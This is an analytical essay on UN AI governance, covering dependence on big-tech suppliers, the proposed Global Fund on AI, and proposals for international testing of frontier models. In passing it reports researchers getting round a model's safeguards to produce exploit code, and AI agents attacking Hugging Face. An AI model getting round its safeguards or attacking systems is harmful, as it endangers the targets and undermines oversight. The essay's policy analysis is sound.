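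## Does the UN's own plan deepen the concentration the panel warns about?

Developing countries went to Geneva asking for money and computing power, and the UN's main answer is a fund that large technology companies might help to supply. Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that help of this kind could strengthen the companies whose power worries the Panel. McNeil, a doctoral candidate at McMaster University in Canada, published the essay two weeks after the Geneva meeting. The argument has four steps:

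1. The UN wants AI to spread quickly, especially in the Global South.
2. That takes private investment, chips, cloud services, models and expertise.
3. A few companies control most of these.
4. Spreading AI therefore strengthens those companies and makes more countries depend on them.

McNeil gives the example of a country whose own firms build data centres at home. If those firms fill them with NVIDIA chips, use Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and run OpenAI's models, the country has more AI capacity but not necessarily more control over it.

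The essay draws on a longer study in which McNeil traces how the UN has written about AI since 2019. By McNeil's account, the UN has consistently presented AI adoption as a condition of development and has favoured private investment, cross-border data flows and training in emerging markets. It asks how more countries can join the AI economy and assumes that they should. *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, also by McNeil, examines how companies took part in the expert groups and consultations behind the OECD's AI principles. Studies of documents and committees can show what an organisation favours and who took part, but not whether UN programmes made any country more dependent on its suppliers.

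### Does the UN want AI to spread quickly?

The wider UN clearly looks to private money to help build AI capacity. In *Objective 5.9*, the passage of the Global Digital Compact that led to the Fund, member states stress the importance of more investment in AI capacity, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". Guterres said in New Delhi in February that a fund would be a small price for "AI diffusion that benefits all – including the businesses building AI", according to the UN text of the speech.

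The Panel is more cautious. It lists "rapid, unchecked deployment" among the dangers and argues that access alone brings little benefit, which is a reason for countries to prepare before they buy. McNeil is therefore unfair to write that the Panel advocates rapid global diffusion. McNeil also describes the Fund as the Panel's proposed response to dependence, although the Panel mentions it in one sentence and attributes the idea to Guterres.

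Other passages support McNeil better. The Panel writes that wider access to compute would reduce poorer countries' dependence "while opening new markets for suppliers". It suggests that developers could give local firms compute credits and preferential access to their models. It also explains what attracts private investors, including reliable energy, sites for data centres and clear law on copyrighted training data. The Panel treats the suppliers' growth here as part of the remedy, and doesn't ask how that fits with its warning about concentration.

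### The Global Fund on AI

The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund in 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked Guterres for options for voluntary funding of AI capacity-building. He replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which contains the fullest description of the fund.

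Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Those in the lowest have unreliable electricity and internet, few specialists and little usable data, while those in the highest build foundation models. The Fund would mainly help the lowest tier get a national strategy and a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. Guterres writes that private investors rarely put money into these countries because the returns are too low. That weakens McNeil's second step for the poorest countries, where the plan relies first on grants from governments and philanthropies.

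The 2025 design would start the Fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to support a group of countries for two to four years. In New Delhi, Guterres set the target at $3 billion. Divided equally among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, that would give each about $33 million. At this year's projected rate, the five largest American spenders on data centres together invest $3 billion about every day and a half. Even if every dollar of the Fund went to those companies, their share of the world's AI would hardly change. But the Fund could greatly affect which company a small country's government relies on.

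Governments and philanthropies would provide the core money, with development banks as partners. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower, so the idea works only if the largest platforms join. Other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments, and cancelling a country's debts if it invests the same amount in AI.

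By early December 2026 the Fund appeared to have no confirmed pledges and no launch date. In July, Guterres was still promising recommendations "soon", according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The delay comes despite wide interest in AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the General Assembly's autumn debate, many of them concerned about fair access. But Guterres, the Fund's sponsor, leaves office this month after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's work on AI.

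### Cash or donated computing power

McNeil worries about a Fund that relies on large technology companies, whether they give money or contribute compute, models, training and expertise. But cash would leave a country less dependent on those companies than cloud credits would. Suppose a health ministry receives help worth $3 million over three years. With cash, it can compare suppliers, buy a few servers and hire engineers. If the help comes as credits for one company's cloud, the ministry has to build its system there, and its staff learn that company's tools. In the fourth year, it must pay about $1 million to stay or pay to move everything elsewhere.

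| Form of help | Who chooses the supplier? | What the country has when the help ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | The country | Whatever it bought, and the staff it trained |
| Cloud credits | The donor | Software that may be costly to move, and a bill |
| Free access to a closed model | The donor | Nothing, unless it starts paying |
| Donated servers | The donor | The machines, if it can afford power and repairs |
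| Help with an open-weight model | The country, if it picks the model | A working model that nobody can withdraw |

Cash doesn't end dependence, since much of it would still buy NVIDIA chips, but it lets the country change suppliers later. Gifts in kind vary in how much dependence they create. The 2025 plan cites a project in Nepal that combined donated equipment with open-source medical records and trained local health workers, which left skills and software in the country. A gift makes a country dependent when the donor can withdraw it and the recipient can't easily replace it.

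According to McNeil, the danger arises to the extent that the Fund depends on such companies. The 2025 design partly avoids this by raising the core money from governments and philanthropies, and by separating the Fund from a "matching mechanism" for donated services. It would also keep commercial interests from dominating the Fund's decisions and make contributions public. But the advisory body's original proposal included pooling in-kind gifts, so the Fund and the matching mechanism could merge again.

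The plan for the matching mechanism supports McNeil's case better than anything the essay quotes. Guterres writes that companies could offer services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Countries would have to request the help, and it would have to fit their national strategies. But the plan doesn't limit what companies may ask for in return, or require that countries be able to move their data and software to a competitor. Guterres ends by describing neglected regions as future "new markets". He is understandably trying to persuade companies to contribute, but a company that offers low prices to win customers will prefer customers who find it hard to leave.

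### A commission with the suppliers on it

The AI for Good Global Commission is a separate UN initiative, convened by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It scheduled its first meeting for 8 July in Geneva, the day after the Global Dialogue ended. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, co-chair it. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, lists among the members Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy, Microsoft's Brad Smith and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* (2026) also lists the heads of Qualcomm, Vodafone and Reliance Industries.

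Benioff named "strengthening AI infrastructure" first among the topics for the opening meeting. The commission's members include the head of the leading designer of AI chips and executives from two of the largest cloud companies, along with officials from Namibia and Nigeria, whose governments may become customers. The commission can't make rules or force anyone to buy anything, but it gives sellers regular contact with heads of state while governments decide what to build.

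No civil-society or academic representatives sit on the commission. An open letter to the head of the ITU objected to this, and Stokel-Walker reports that one signatory was Sonia Livingstone, a member of the Panel. She argued that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI. Her signature is a good reason not to treat the Panel and the commission as one body with one view. Salesforce's chief scientist also sits on the Panel, which links the two bodies, but that alone doesn't show that the company influenced either one.

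The case for including executives is that poor countries need what these companies own. A commission of only governments and charities could agree on principles but have no chips to offer. Still, the UN's commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission of 2010, whose record suggests modest expectations. After 15 years of its advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

### Countries or owners?

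Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* goes further than McNeil. The foundation, a human rights group in Southeast Asia, objects to the Panel's repeated comparisons between states. It argues that a call centre worker in Manila and a customer service worker in London who lose their jobs to the same AI have more in common with each other than with the shareholders of the company behind it. In its view, the Panel's language of capacity and access obscures the question of ownership, and the Global Fund would obscure it further.

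This criticism is right about the remedies. The Panel discusses closing the AI divide in terms of a country's infrastructure, talent and institutions, but a country could improve all three while the profits went to a few investors. The Panel's figures on each country's share of computing power also don't show who within a country gains. Including Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power five companies own would have helped readers see the divides both between and within countries.

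The foundation is wrong, however, to write that the Panel keeps silent about companies. The Panel says that a handful of firms control AI's main inputs, that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and access, and that they may be able to charge high prices. It also warns that income could shift from workers to the owners of capital. Manushya quotes the Panel's "core unresolved question", who captures the surplus, and complains that the Panel never answers it. An honest answer would have been difficult because there is still so little evidence on how AI affects wages and growth.

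States are still a sensible unit of analysis for some questions. The Manila worker depends on the Philippine government for unemployment benefits, and that government loses tax revenue when the work moves abroad. The London worker's government may be much better able to help. Dividing people only into owners and everyone else would hide this difference.

### Open models and shared data centres

McNeil's data centre depends on foreign suppliers for its model, cloud services and chips. A country can download an open-weight model instead of renting OpenAI's, and run it on its own servers instead of in Amazon's cloud, but the chips are much harder to replace. So McNeil's fourth step holds for chip companies however AI spreads, while companies that sell closed models and cloud services gain only if countries choose them.

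A country that adopts a Chinese open-weight model still relies on the model's developer for the next version, but less than it would rely on a cloud provider. Chatham House says many governments face a difficult choice between American proprietary systems and Chinese open ones.

Pooled regional compute also creates dependence, because a country without a data centre relies on the neighbour that hosts one. But partners can agree on prices and rules in advance, and each has some say. They should also get better terms on chips by buying together. Chatham House points to an African initiative that develops models in local languages and prices its services in local currencies, which protects customers if their currency falls against the dollar. It also cites a Brazilian plan to support 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa.

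These projects need money that may not arrive. An African AI summit in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion fund, 20 times Guterres's target, but he warned that several such announcements had no identified source of funding. Okolo and Raji (2026) describe a cycle of dependency and exclusion in AI but see national and regional strategies as a possible way out.

The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) notes that Europe has ASML, a large market to regulate and the capital to build alternatives, yet its present efforts still fall short of the scale of its dependence. A poor country has none of these advantages. The essay argues that powerful blocs leave such countries to choose whom to align with, and make this look like their only choice.

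### Is dependence worse than exclusion?

Guterres argues that AI should be spread because countries left out will fall further behind. He repeated this argument in Shanghai in July, warning that AI could widen inequality without international cooperation, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). McNeil's essay doesn't compare the harm of depending on foreign AI with the harm of going without AI.

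A rough test is whether

g > q × c

where g is what a country gains from a foreign service each year after paying for it, q is the chance of losing the service in a given year, and c is what a sudden loss would cost. Suppose a tax office gains $2 million a year and a sudden loss would cost it $10 million. It is better off with the service unless the chance of losing it is above 20% a year. If the office keeps its old procedures ready and so cuts the cost of a loss to $4 million, the limit rises to 50%.

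By this test, most countries should use foreign AI for tasks such as translating leaflets or advising farmers, where losing it would only be a nuisance. They should be much more careful with payments, hospitals and power grids. Countries can lose access, as happened this year when the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models before restoring them. A service can also do damage while it is available. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, describes a government department that used generative AI to draft its AI policy and didn't check the results, which contained unverified references.

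The test covers one country at a time, but McNeil's argument is strongest when many countries' choices are considered together. Each of 100 governments could be right to choose the cheapest foreign service, yet together they could leave one supplier with no serious competitor. They would all then face higher prices and less choice. No small country can prevent that alone by refusing to buy, so the Panel's suggestion of coalitions that pool resources answers McNeil better than the Fund does. However, the Panel does not say who would lead such a coalition, and its phrase "countries or major stakeholders" would allow the dominant companies to join.

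### Could the Panel have recommended redistribution?

McNeil criticises the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over chips, data and models. But the Panel's mandate forbids it from recommending any policy, so this criticism applies instead to the governments that wrote the mandate. McNeil accepts that the UN can't force redistribution, but wants it at least to admit that spreading AI and reducing concentration are different goals.

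The mandate left the Panel room to assess more options. The Panel's passage on closing the AI divide lists measures such as attracting private investment, pairing universities, offering compute credits and setting up AI safety institutes. It leaves out competition law, publicly owned computing power and rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers. The Panel could have described the evidence on those measures as neutrally as it described the others. Instead, it gave governments a list that would suit the largest companies, whether or not anyone intended that.

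The more serious criticism applies to the wider UN. Guterres's office proposed trading cheap services for market access, and the ITU built a commission around executives and left out their critics. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, has himself warned of an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few American postcodes (GeekWire, *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated*, 2026). His defence is that new efforts such as the Panel can help shift power and opportunity towards the Global South (Cheney, *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, 2026).

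That is possible, but a seat at a meeting gives a country little power over its suppliers. Before the Geneva meeting, civil-society groups from developing countries asked for more, calling for "a South-led AI paradigm" that serves development, human rights and the environment (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). Chatham House defends the UN's approach on narrower grounds, arguing that countries can strengthen their position by linking their projects and agreeing on common standards, provided the UN guards against undue corporate influence. Common standards could make it easier to change suppliers, and a hospital that can move its records and software to another provider can credibly ask for a lower price.

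## Should a UN agency inspect the companies that build frontier AI?

Governments that depend on foreign AI usually also rely on safety tests run by others. Britain and the United States test some frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the leading developers. Gabriel Accascina, who once ran a knowledge management group at the UN Development Programme, wants the UN to do the same for the other 191 countries. He argued for this in *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, an opinion essay PassBlue published on 6 July 2026, the day the Geneva Dialogue opened.

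Accascina argues that the UN works only on the "demand side" of AI, where people use it, and not on the "supply side", where companies train, test and release it. The UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders. A few governments and companies are settling these matters among themselves, and he expects later decisions to extend whatever they set up now.

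As a small first step, he proposes that the UN form a standing evaluation unit under UN80, the current programme to reform the UN Secretariat. The unit would use assets the UN already has, such as the International Computing Centre, which provides computer services to UN bodies. The UN would then invite developers to extend to the unit the agreements they already honour in London and Washington. He thinks they would accept, because a UN test would reassure customers in more countries and spare the companies separate national deals.

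### The export controls of June 2026

Accascina's main example is the US government's decision to restrict Anthropic's most capable models. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, the company received an order to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

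Amazon researchers prompted the order by reporting that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. This is one side's account, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the government's concern.

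Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Accascina's essay describes the selective release but does not mention that the controls ended six days before its publication.

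His worry about dependence on Washington still has a basis. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

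But a UN evaluation unit would not have kept the models online. Anthropic writes that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had already spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, and the order came anyway. The order would also have locked most of a UN unit's staff out of the models they were supposed to test, because they would be foreign nationals. The unit could give countries better information about a model's safety, but it could not guarantee them access to the model.

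### How the IAEA works

Accascina's precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its role grew with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the treaty as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. The countries without weapons must also accept IAEA inspections.

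Each of these countries declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The basic calculation is

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure only 505 kg, either 5 kg is missing or the measurements are slightly wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a gap of 5 kg needs an explanation.

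This method works only for material that the inspectors know about. Iraq hid a weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol applies only to countries that accept it, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that even then inspectors work within the limits the country has agreed to.

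The IAEA cannot force its way into a site or punish a government. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors could not stop North Korea, but their expulsion warned other countries that something was wrong.

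### Counting uranium and copying software

The accounting method fails for AI models because a thief can copy a model without removing it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes. The original stays in place, so the closing stock is unchanged and the calculation shows nothing missing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" that did not solve this problem would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

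*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a good reply. A finished model is only software, but training one takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. The paper estimates that if the trend continues, the largest training runs in 2030 will use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100. A site that large would be hard to hide, so inspectors could count chips instead of models.

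Counting chips would still be hard. Researchers who rely on public sources miss most of the world's AI computing capacity, and smugglers have taken large numbers of chips into China. Inspectors with a legal right to records would find more. They would know who could train a frontier model, but they would still have to test the model to learn what it can do. Counting chips also would not help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

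### Voluntary tests and trade secrets

The IAEA's inspections are based on a treaty, and a country that refuses them risks losing nuclear trade. A developer that refused Accascina's unit would lose only a certificate, and the tests in London and Washington already provide something similar. Governments could change this by agreeing to buy only models that the unit had tested. Accascina does not suggest this, although it would give countries that buy AI some power over the companies that sell it.

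The small number of companies makes the task easier. The IAEA covers more than a thousand sites, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. But each model takes a lot of work to inspect. If testing Fable 5's safeguards took 4,000 hours, repeating that work in 30 days would take 25 people working full time (160 hours each), all with skills for which AI companies pay very well.

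Funding would also be a problem. At the launch of the Panel's report, Guterres said that member states pay the UN late or not in full, while the rules made it return unspent funds that it had never received. The General Assembly had agreed the day before to change this rule on a trial basis, according to the UN transcript. Assembling the unit from existing assets would keep the initial cost down, but running computer systems for UN agencies does little to prepare staff for testing a frontier model.

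Companies would also worry about their secrets. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model learns little about how the developer built it, but one who watches the training could learn methods that are very valuable to competitors and easy to pass on. The treaty that bans chemical weapons may be a better guide here than the nuclear one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats both as leading precedents for binding rules on AI. The chemical weapons treaty's inspectors visit privately owned plants, including in the United States and China, under rules that protect confidential information. Trade secrets therefore don't rule out international inspection, but chemical companies admit inspectors because a treaty obliges their governments to ensure access.

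### What the great powers gained from inspection

Accascina acknowledges that the United States and China show little interest in opening their laboratories to inspectors. But he argues that nuclear inspections looked just as unlikely in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union had most of the capability, and that both countries came to prefer "mutual visibility" to "mutual opacity".

History supports him less than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept the inspections it imposes on everyone else. They have voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian sites, but not into their weapons programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles with satellites and, from 1988, with their own inspectors under a treaty between the two countries. The IAEA mainly helped them keep other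 countries from building the bomb.

An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect the countries without frontier laboratories and largely exempt the two countries that have most of these laboratories. This would disadvantage the Global South. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that countries without nuclear weapons already have little control over how the nuclear system enforces its rules.

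Governments created the IAEA 11 years before they agreed on the treaty that made its inspections a general duty, which supports his case for starting small. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that most authors who draw on the IAEA also stress the limits of the comparison. One limit is that governments don't agree on AI's risks, whereas after Hiroshima they all knew what a nuclear weapon could do and feared it.

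*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counters that the most important states largely agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. That may be true, but a government that sees AI as a security threat may respond with secrecy. In June, the US government responded to a suspected weakness by keeping foreigners away from the model.

### Rival plans for outside testing

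OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a different plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. A US-led international forum would set standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's head of global affairs described American state and federal rules as groundwork for such a framework (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026).

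Altman's forum is closer to the nuclear bargain than Accascina's unit is, because countries would get something valuable for taking part. But the United States would lead the forum, and it had just shown how quickly it can cut off foreign users. SiliconANGLE adds that outsiders can see little of what happens inside data centres, so it would be hard to check whether a company was following the rules.

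In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026), who both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI, object that Altman's plan leaves out the UN. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reports and help governments regulate, but would not license every model.

Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition of willing countries, such as Britain, France, India and Japan, begin without the United States or China. The coalition could build on the existing network of national testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It would be easier to start than a universal agency, but most leading developers are in the United States and China, which might stay out. Even if the coalition agreed on how to test a model,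 it might still have no right to see the model before release.

The plan closest to real inspection comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check training as well as finished models and report incidents. His precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation and reports that they have started work at Anthropic.

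These evaluators could catch dangers that a test before release would miss, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents running mainly on an unreleased model. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or publish, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done with METR.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei later called for legislation, which partly answers this objection because a law could set the evaluators' powers without the company's consent.

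| Plan | Who would test | What they could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present national testing | British and American institutes | Models that developers agree to share | Other countries have no say |
| Altman's forum | Independent experts, under US leadership | Not settled | Washington could withhold the reward for joining |
| Chesterman and Hall's agency | Mainly national institutes, to common standards | Whatever those institutes can see | No power over American or Chinese developers |
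| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Outside groups such as METR | Training and internal work, as well as models | Companies set the terms until a law does |
| Accascina's UN unit | UN staff | Models that developers agree to share | Companies and their governments could refuse |

Making tests compulsory would not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A UN unit would have the same problem, with less money and no legal backing.

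### What the Panel's findings support

The Panel found that governments depend largely on developers' own tests, which is a good reason for someone else to test the models. But a national institute, a private auditor or a UN unit could do that, and the Panel does not compare them.

The Panel's findings on language are a better argument for a UN role. It reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and testers in London and Washington have little reason to try Tigrinya or Igbo. This is a reason to involve more countries in choosing the tests, which does not require an agency with a right to enter laboratories.

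Bengio declined at the launch to recommend an international body to examine new models, but he said issues such as the June controls had "motivated the directions" of the Panel's work. According to the United Nations transcript, he hoped the reporter's question would start "a real discussion". Ressa said governments would prescribe policy in Geneva, but the co-chairs' list of areas of agreement from that meeting does not include a body to examine new models.

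### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The United States accepts outside testing when its own government does it. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its Astra model to a voluntary federal review in September, which Altman called a "productive process". But American officials reject international control of AI, and they prefer voluntary arrangements even at home.

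On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord gives the UN no role. The vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei views the accord more favourably, writing that it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

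China supports a central UN role, but its public statements in Geneva did not include an offer to let foreign inspectors into its companies. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also said, on a visit to Washington in September, that AI must develop under human control. A government can support both a central UN role and human control of AI without accepting foreign inspections.

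China and the US chose to deal with each other directly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A channel lets one government warn the other about an accident, but neither can use it to check what the other's companies are building. Dealing directly does fit the nuclear precedent, in which the superpowers handled their most sensitive checks between themselves.

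A UN agency with the right to enter American and Chinese laboratories is therefore very unlikely in the next few years. Accascina's voluntary unit is more realistic because it would need only one willing company to start. Anthropic might be a candidate, since it hopes its work with the US government will become a template for "effective global coordination" (Anthropic). But the US government could stop Anthropic from showing an unreleased model to foreign staff.

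The unit could avoid that obstacle by starting with models already available to the public. It could download open-weight models and pay for access to commercial chatbots, then test both in the languages and for the uses that matter to countries without an institute. It would learn nothing about unreleased models or how companies train them. But it would give those countries useful results straight away, and the UN would gain experienced testers in case the laboratories ever let them in.
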